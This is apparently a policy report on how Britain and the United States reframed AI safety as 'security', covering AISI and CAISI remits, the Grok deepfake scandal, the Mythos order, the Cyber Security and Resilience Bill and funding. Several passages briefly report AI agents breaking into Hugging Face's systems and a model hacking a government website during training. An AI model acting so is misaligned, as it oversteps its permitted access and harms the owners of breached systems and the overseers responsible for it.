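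The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported two objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope, and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for it. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a downgrade of ethics. He also worried that if the government stopped looking at what data goes into models, the biggest internet platforms would decide that alone. A DSIT spokesperson told the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

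The spokesperson's claim is hard to reconcile with what ministers said in 2023, and the institute's stated remit did shrink. Rishi Sunak had promised that the institute would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, and bias was on the original list of subjects for its tests.

The renaming may not have changed the AI Security Institute's work. Before the change, the institute invited researchers to apply for grants to study AI's broader effects on society. Its suggested topics included misinformation, critical infrastructure and the labour market, but not bias. The institute's staff may have lost interest in bias, or never had much, well before Kyle ruled it out.

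### What AISI has worked on since

AISI set out a new research agenda in May 2025, according to the industry association techUK (2025). The AI Security Institute lists six areas:

- cyber misuse;
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone make a weapon;
- criminal misuse;
- autonomous systems, which includes loss of control;
- societal resilience, or the risks that appear as frontier models spread through the economy and society;
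- human influence, which includes manipulation.

The first four follow Kyle's letter closely, and the last two go well beyond it. In the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the Societal Resilience team names emotional dependence on AI as one of its four priorities, alongside fraud, instability in financial markets and overreliance on AI in services such as energy grids. The team also acknowledges that chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm. Some staff at the renamed institute are therefore studying the kind of relationship that Sewell Setzer had with a chatbot.

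For a report in December 2025, AISI surveyed 2,028 people in Britain. *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* reports that a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, and 4% did so every day. AISI called for more research and cited the death of Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. The survey does not show how often such use harms people.

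In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen comes closer to that question. She presented findings from her team at AISI, which has studied nearly 100,000 people interacting with AI systems. In studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less, and emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. People became most attached to systems that expressed a moderate interest in a relationship. These results concern dependence, so they don't show how many users come to serious harm.

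AISI has also funded outside research on the subject. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* announced an AISI grant to investigate the design of AI companions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* lists AISI as one of two funders of a separate survey of 2,000 adults. In April 2026 AISI published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

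According to *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, AISI's December report did not consider whether AI might soon put people out of work or how it affects the environment. AISI said its task was to study the societal effects closely tied to what AI can do, rather than more "diffuse" ones. Discrimination is not among its six areas either, although it can harm individuals directly, for example by costing them a job.

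Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" has therefore held up better than his critics feared, with discrimination as the main exception. But a future director could drop AISI's work on emotional dependence without a minister having to announce anything. Kyle mentioned it in neither the letter nor the statement, and the institute says its list of areas may change.

### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

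CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was blunter than Kyle about his reasons for renaming it. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained, without giving an example, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was to focus its model testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

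If "demonstrable" were a standard of evidence, suicides linked to chatbots would come before biological weapons. Lutnick may have meant risks that testers can demonstrate in a laboratory, for example by giving a model a network to break into. That meaning would exclude speculation about distant futures, but it would not explain why everyday harms are missing.

The statement gives the centre six tasks, and preventing harm is only part of them:

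- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the state of international competition;
- look for hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
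- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help secure US dominance of international standards.

The third and sixth tasks concern trade and rivalry more than safety. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not mention fraud, child sexual abuse or loss of control.

A few months earlier, the policy writer Dean Ball had argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the institute had no work on bias to remove. Many people in Washington believed that it was trying to make AI "woke". Ball replied that, as far as he knew, it had never published a document of that sort, and that most of its staff were there because they worried about catastrophe. It was the parent body, NIST, that worked on bias and misinformation, and its framework for managing AI risk covers such topics. Ball blamed the confusion on the Biden administration, which had used "AI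 safety" for everything from algorithmic bias to human extinction, so that people who disliked one part came to distrust the rest.

Ball was trying to save the institute from closure, so he had a reason to play down anything that might offend Republicans. But he was also a critic of Biden's AI policy, and Lutnick named no examples of censorship, which fits Ball's account. If Ball was right, the American renaming ended very little research on bias at the institute and mostly removed a word that the new administration associated with its opponents.

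### Security as a third category

A government that chooses the word "security" is not just renaming the catastrophic framing. The table compares the two ministers' instructions with AISI's later research.

| Harm | Kyle's remit for AISI | AISI's research since | Lutnick's remit for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Included | Yes | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Yes | Included |
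| Loss of control | Included, as a risk of the future | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Fraud | Included | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Accidents from overreliance on AI | Not mentioned | Yes, for critical services | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination | Excluded | Not among its six areas | Not mentioned |

Kyle's list makes most sense as a list of deliberate harms. Voice-cloning fraud therefore counts as a security problem despite being an everyday harm, but a diagnostic tool that fails minority patients does not, because nobody intends the harm, even if it kills more people than the fraud does. Loss of control is the exception, which Kyle included by treating the model itself as a possible source of the threat.

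Including some ordinary crimes benefits their victims. The AI Security Institute describes a criminal misuse team that starts by asking what AI helps criminals do now and what it will help them do in future, with advice from the government's experts on serious crime. The institute was slow to turn this work into protection. In July 2025, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute had not yet decided what its interventions would be. In February 2026, the institute published a method for evaluating how much models help with fraud and cybercrime, which should at least make the problem easier to measure.

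Rights harms also fit the category badly because they often come from an employer, a bank or a government office using AI for a lawful purpose. A security institute looks for adversaries, and it works closely with the state, whose own benefits system or police force may be making the biased decisions. Someone else has to watch those users of AI, so it matters whether Kyle's alternative arrangements for bias were substantial.

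### CAISI and the loss of public reports

Safety testers normally want people to read their results. As ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out, American officials crash-test cars and share the data with the public. Security officials have good reason to be more careful, because attackers can also use a detailed account of how a model could help them. In 2026 CAISI moved from the openness of safety testing towards the caution of security work.

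In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. The article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that a national security memo from the same period mentions security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

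The centre kept testing, but few people with power seem to have used the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as peripheral to two of the summer's biggest decisions: the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the delay to OpenAI's GPT 5.6. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended on a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president. According to Transformer, the technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

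On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In early November, ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader, since Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

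The American institute still publishes some guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that it wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency for dealing with AI agents that act without instruction during training or testing. Its work therefore includes loss of control, which Lutnick had not mentioned. But these practices are advice to developers, whereas the missing reports were public accounts of how particular models had performed. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had also not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

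An institute with a security remit can still publish its results. AISI has had such a remit since February 2025, and it has since published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its findings on emotional support. But a security remit also gives officials a respectable reason to withhold results, and CAISI had little protection when they used it. Its responsibilities are not written into law, and neither the government nor the companies have to listen to it.

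In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, the British institute, until American officials had tested them (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). AISI confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the companies and the US government (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). When a government treats a model as a security asset, even an ally's testers may have to negotiate for access.

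### Who is responsible in Britain now

When Kyle wrote his letter, one secretary of state was responsible for AISI, for online safety and for the programmes on bias. That is no longer the case. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and press reports from the time give the following division:

| Subject | Department since July 2026 |
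|---|---|
| AISI, AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Online safety, misinformation, cyber policy | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Equality policy | Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government |

The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* reports that AISI now sits in the same office as the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which brings it closer to power. But its researchers on emotional dependence work for a different department from DCMS, whose ministers are in charge of online safety. If AISI finds that a companion app is harming teenagers, it has to persuade those ministers to take the problem seriously. The Record noted a similar split in security, where the reorganisation separated AI security from cyber policy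 for the first time.

Work on bias has fared worst, and Birtwistle's question about who has a plan is harder to answer now than when he asked it. In 2025 Kyle told his critics that his department would deal with bias, but that department no longer exists. The Cabinet Office did not say in its fact sheet who would take over the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the work on AI assurance. The equality office may take an interest in algorithms, but the announcement does not give it that job.

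Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* explains. Tech Policy Press's *Burnham’s first week redraws the map of UK tech governance* warned that Burnham may have spread AI policy so thinly that no one can manage it. Some parts of government have since cooperated. Narayan said in October that AISI, DCMS and the National Cyber Security Centre were helping to plan the government's response for when AI agents cause serious harm.

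In the same statement, Narayan described everyday harm but acted mainly on security. He began with people who lose money to deepfakes and people whom blackmailers humiliate with fake nude images. He then announced more testing of frontier models, a wider programme to find weaknesses in government software (two pilots had already dealt with 1,352 of them), plans for incidents with AI agents, and possible changes to a cybersecurity bill. Better cyber defences protect ordinary people too, but none of the measures was aimed at fake nudes or deepfake fraud. Ministers could use their powers under the Crime and Policing Act against some of that. This time the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about the lack of regulation. Its policy lead, Nuala Polo, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

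By the end of November, the word "safety" was back in use. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He relied on a letter in which AISI warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. "Safety" now had a narrower meaning than in 2023, mainly keeping humans in control of AI. Burnham's four proposed principles for the agreement cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none of them mentions discrimination.

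## What makes a government turn from one kind of harm to the other?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a visible incident that pushes a problem up the political agenda. *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland's study of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gave the usual definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or one group of people. Officials and the public learn of it at roughly the same time, so officials cannot decide how to present the problem before anyone asks about it.

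An event alone rarely produces a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and that these moments pass quickly. Civil servants and campaigners therefore keep proposals ready until an event makes them look necessary.

Everyday harm and catastrophic risk usually don't produce an event of this kind. Deaths after conversations with chatbots happen one by one, and a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never find out about the bias. An AI catastrophe would focus attention, but none has happened. In 2026, however, a burst of sexual images, a new model from Anthropic and a break-in by AI agents each preceded new measures in Britain or the United States.

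### Grok and the gap in British law

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use in its own app or on X, Musk's social network. At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, and the requests soon grew much more explicit. The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026) cites a Guardian analysis that found as many as 6,000 bikini requests an hour by the end of the first week of January. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights online child sexual abuse material, warned that criminals had used Grok to make such material.

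The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the material showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Of those images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, though an AI model estimated the ages. AI Forensics also identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political figures, which may have helped to focus politicians' attention on the problem.

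This was everyday harm, but it had most of the features of a focusing event. It grew within days, harmed mostly women, and was visible to anyone because Grok's account posted the images on a public network. If people had made the same images in a private app, the police and the press might have taken months to notice.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By then X had limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which Downing Street said merely made unlawful images "a premium service". Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, promised to support Ofcom if it needed to block X in Britain.

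Ofcom could move within a week because it already had a law to enforce. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. But Parliament wrote the act mainly for services where users share material with each other, which someone using a chatbot alone does not do. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reported that on 3 February Ofcom said its investigation did not include xAI and that the law limited its ability to look into images from standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore investigate how an image spread on X, but not how someone made it in the Grok app.

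On 16 February, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close this gap. Ziady reports in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* that the government planned to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to require chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content or face fines. "Today we are closing loopholes that put children at risk," Starmer said.

Ministers asked Parliament for a power to write such rules later. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, senior ministers would be able to change any part of the act to deal with illegal AI-generated material. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in March that the government had drafted the power broadly because no stable technical line separates one kind of chatbot from another. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, had proposed making it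 an offence to supply a chatbot that advises on terrorism. According to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, she replied that the government's version "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". She also objected that one minister would be able to rewrite an act that Parliament had spent years debating.

Both sides had a point. A law that defined "chatbot" in 2026 might be out of date by 2028, just as the 2023 act had become outdated and left the gap that hampered Ofcom. But a power to make rules protects nobody until a minister uses it, and ministers face less pressure to use it once the scandal has passed.

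The power is now section 216A of the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that ministers can use it against the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist serious crimes ("priority offences" under the act). It applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, and companies that break the act could face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. Ministers could use it to cover the Grok app, but probably not a companion chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it, unless a crime was also involved.

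Under the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, companies must take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint and stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). New offences cover tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that they apply to individuals as well as companies. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that one offence targets AI models optimised to produce abuse material, often with the likeness of real children.

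The Grok scandal caused only part of this. The government had introduced the bill early in 2025, and the offence on models for making child abuse material was in it from the start. The scandal's clearest effect was to add chatbots to a bill that was already well on its way to becoming law.

According to Rough, ministers had still not used the chatbot power by mid-October. The loophole was therefore still open eight months after Starmer said he was closing it. Hanson had told peers that the government would consult before making any rules, and that both houses of Parliament would have to approve them.

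The investigation into X was also unfinished on 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In some circumstances, users who had not proved their age had still been able to see pornography behind X's age check. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom set aside the children's safety part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom was then concentrating on whether X had met its duties on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional decision, but it could eventually fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

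Some of the fastest protection came on the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom could not investigate. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, xAI acted early in the year to stop people from using the service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. The company, now called SpaceXAI, later blocked British users from making or viewing pornography with the service's image tool, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. All of these changes followed talks with Ofcom. But unless ministers extend the act to such services, it is unclear what Ofcom could do if the company reversed them.

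### Mythos and the voluntary order in Washington

In December 2025 President Trump told his staff to draft a federal law that would override state laws on AI but leave child safety laws alone. The White House published the resulting legislative framework on 20 March 2026, putting child protection first among its aims and asking Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI developers. Under a law of that kind, California could probably keep the parts of SB 243 that protect minors from companion chatbots, but SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, would be far more likely to be overridden. Congress has not passed such a law.

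In April, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of security flaws in software. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that some had gone unnoticed for years. Defenders can use a list of such flaws to repair software, but attackers can also use it to break in. Governments therefore had reason to want early access to the model and to worry about who else might get it.

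The White House prepared an executive order on frontier models in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had earlier likened the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines before sale. The White House invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office for the signing, then abruptly cancelled it after an overnight campaign by technology figures including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something that "doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

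He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It is almost entirely about hacking, and its main provisions are as follows:

- Within 30 days, the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and organises the repairs.
- Within 60 days, officials design classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency then decides which models qualify.
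- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This does not appear to be a concession made to win the executives' support, because the May draft had ruled out licensing too. Officials had evidently given up the idea of an "FDA for AI" before the cancelled ceremony. Lennett points to a different change, the cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Agencies now have less time to test a model and repair the flaws it finds before other organisations start using it.

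The order defines danger more narrowly than SB 53 does. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, and neither would a chatbot that encouraged suicide. The administration had turned towards catastrophic risk, but mainly towards hacking, the one form of it that Mythos had made hard to ignore.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the voluntary label a fiction and warned that officials could use such an open-ended order to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content. Thierer was partly right. In the summer, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which showed that it would restrict a model without a licensing law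 if it was worried enough. Companies that know this may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

The case that Mythos caused the order is that the order came about two months later and deals with the kind of ability that made the model famous. But Mythos was an odd focusing event, because it had hurt nobody and the news came from the company that made it. Anthropic could choose when to announce the danger and how to describe it, which an oil company cannot do after a spill. It also had a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful. The concern was still justified. AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

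### The Hugging Face intrusion and the Cyber Bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament in May 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding what Computer Weekly called a "kill switch". The bill toughens cybersecurity rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, extends them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, and requires all of these to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Sobel's proposal would have let ministers shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have had to install the equipment for this and hold regular emergency exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, as did ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on AI, but the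 government did not endorse it.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The government then announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Rough describes this as a reaction to that summer's events. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that, by 4 September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

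Sobel introduced a separate bill the same month, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can get around or disable the human authorities responsible. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, but they can make a minister's own proposals look moderate.

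On 12 October the government said it would "explore" changes to the cyber bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as one of the risks the government had in mind. Officials would also look at how organisations could report near misses, in which an AI system does something dangerous but causes no damage. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that protections would only be "considered", changes "explored" and reporting "looked at". She added that any duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to the companies that make the AI.

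Her complaint was partly out of date a week later. On 19 October, shortly before a budget that gave AISI more money, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Detailed regulations and consultation with industry are to follow.

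Commentators disagree about how strong the new clause is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, she writes, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak, because it lets the government gather information after an incident in which people lose "oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves organisations to report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her.

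The two descriptions are compatible, because a government can have wide powers to inspect and test but be able to use them only after something has gone wrong. Even these limited powers would be a real change for Britain, which has no law on the developers of frontier models. But an inquiry after an attack on a hospital does more to protect other hospitals from later attacks than to help the one already hit.

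The bill had still not become law at the start of December. By then, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had given ministers another reason to hurry. Andy Burnham cited the bill after the attack, and said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI. The bill does not yet cover government services such as the department's, but 10 Downing Street promised to pass it and to add a commitment to review whether it should cover them.

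Sobel's failed amendment gives a rough measure of how much the Hugging Face intrusion changed. In May, the government would not endorse an AI clause in the cyber bill. In October, it tabled its own, although this clause gave powers to investigate AI systems, whereas Sobel had wanted powers to shut them down. Miller says the intrusion is widely seen as the reason, but there are other possible reasons. Burnham became prime minister in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, and in September, as AFP reported, it emerged that another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training. The intrusion probably made the clause much easier to argue for, but a new prime minister with a strong interest in AI might have wanted one anyway.

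### Why the responses differed

| | Grok images (Britain) | Mythos (United States) | Hugging Face intrusion (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sexualised images of real women and children, January 2026 | A model that finds software flaws in large numbers, April 2026 | AI agents break into a company's systems, disclosed in July 2026 |
| Victims | Many people, often identifiable | None known | One company, with no known injury to a person |
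| Delay | One week from Ofcom's first contact to an investigation; under four months to a new act | About two months to an order | About three months to a proposed clause |
| Instrument | Online Safety Act; Crime and Policing Act | Executive order | Clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Binding or voluntary | Binding on image tools and platforms; no rules for standalone chatbots by mid-October | Voluntary for developers | Binding if Parliament passes it, with details to follow |

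Visible victims seem to explain how quickly governments act better than how strongly they act. Ofcom opened its case within a week, and Starmer made his promise about six weeks after the images became national news. Yet the victims' visibility did not get the chatbot rules written, and Mythos led to a presidential order without having harmed anyone. All three triggers were sudden and public. Biased hiring is neither, so a government that waits for such triggers is likely to leave it alone, however many people it affects.

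Existing law did more to determine whether a response was binding. The same company's chatbot could make the same image on X or in the Grok app, but Ofcom could investigate only what happened on X because of how Parliament worded a 2023 act. British ministers also had two suitable bills moving through Parliament. Trump had no comparable bill close to passing, and an executive order generally cannot place new duties on private companies unless a statute allows it. The available bill also shapes what a measure contains. A clause in a cyber bill has to be about cyber risk, and AFP reported that Britain's October plans against biological threats came separately, in the budget.

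Musk fought both governments and did better in Washington. In January he said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", and The Week quoted a warning that a ban on X would cause uproar there. British ministers went ahead with the new offences anyway. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said he was proud to have helped "stand up to the richest man in the world". In May, Musk and a few others stopped a presidential signing overnight, although the order came back within weeks. The subject probably made a difference too, because few companies want to defend sexual images of people who never agreed to them, while an executive can respectably object that government testing slows everyone down.

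Trump's remark about a "blocker" shows how fear of China can weaken a safety measure, but he made it straight after the lobbying, so that fear may have been his reason or only his public explanation. In Britain, which has no such lead to protect, the worry is that foreign developers will release their best models there late, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so any legal cause must lie in other rules, such as those on data or online safety. AISI's testers also had to wait for new American models in September, reportedly because the White House had asked the companies to hold them back.

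## Where does the public money go?

Britain's October 2026 Budget included at least £415 million for what ministers call AI security, mainly defences against biological threats, cyberattacks and AI systems that people cannot control. Spending on everyday harm is much harder to add up, because most of it is done by regulators that also deal with data leaks, pornography sites and false advertising, and companies pay for some of it through fees that never appear in a Budget. Comparing only the announced sums therefore probably overstates the gap between the two.

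### Britain's October 2026 package

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release from four days before the Budget, lists four main security items, all in cash:

- £120 million more for AISI;
- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, made up of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures;
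- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks and includes a £25 million fund for British firms;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

These add up to £415 million, the same total as in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The industry association puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, so well over half goes to security. It had lobbied for more AISI funding, and it describes the money for AI security and cyber defence as new.

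HM Treasury does not give a spending period for any of the four items. AISI's £120 million would triple its planned budget for the year if spent in one year, but would raise its annual budget by half if spread evenly over four.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) followed on 28 October. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms the sums for AISI and biosecurity. It also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, and £154 million for strengthening cyber defences. The £154 million may include the £130 million for the shield and the new centre, so the security total is either £479 million or, if the two amounts are separate, £609 million.

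TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* also confuses these figures. The summary at the top lists £200 million for the lab and £160 million for the two cyber projects. The Treasury's cash figures are £100 million for the lab and £130 million for the cyber projects, and the £200 million is the value of the companies' contributions.

Little in the package targets everyday harm. The Treasury's release lists no money for Ofcom or for the data protection and equality regulators. A further £60 million is for buying innovative products in health and social care and in AI security, "assurance and safe adoption". Some of that could pay for checks on biased software. The Treasury also promises £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which fits neither the catastrophic risk nor the everyday harm framing.

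Better cyber defences protect ordinary people mostly by protecting the organisations they rely on. James Mackay of MetaCompliance told Professional Security that most of the security funding went to national-level defence. He said that many attacks start with human error and that AI makes attacks aimed at people much harder to spot. His firm sells staff training, so he has an interest in saying this, but the point applies to someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice.

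### What AISI and CAISI receive each year

DSIT (2025) set out AISI's regular budget in research plans published while the department still housed the institute. AISI was to receive £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for the same period. According to a footnote, the money would maintain the institute's current operations, so before October 2026 ministers were planning a small cut followed by a freeze. DSIT warns that its bodies' actual spending may differ from these plans.

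In May 2026 a New York Times article, which The Indian Express reprinted, gave a larger figure, reporting that AISI had £360 million in government backing. This happens to equal the £240 million plan plus October's £120 million, but the article came out five months before the Budget. It gives no breakdown, and the total may include money that AISI will not spend until 2030.

The same article says AISI has roughly 100 employees and pays all but its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Even if everyone earned that maximum, salaries would come to about £15 million, so most of the budget must go on other things, presumably including computing power and grants to outside researchers.

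CAISI, the American institute (renamed CAISSI in September), has far less. Congress gave it "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years. The 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, also directs at least $55 million to AI research at NIST, CAISI's parent body. NIST's AI work has included work on bias, so some of that money counts as spending on everyday harm.

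Transformer's estimate of about $15 million for CAISI's funding for the year includes half of a $10 million loan that runs over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers have given priority since May 2025 to projects that repay in full, although they may accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity work. If CAISI has to repay the full amount, the loan only lets it spend some of a later year's budget early.

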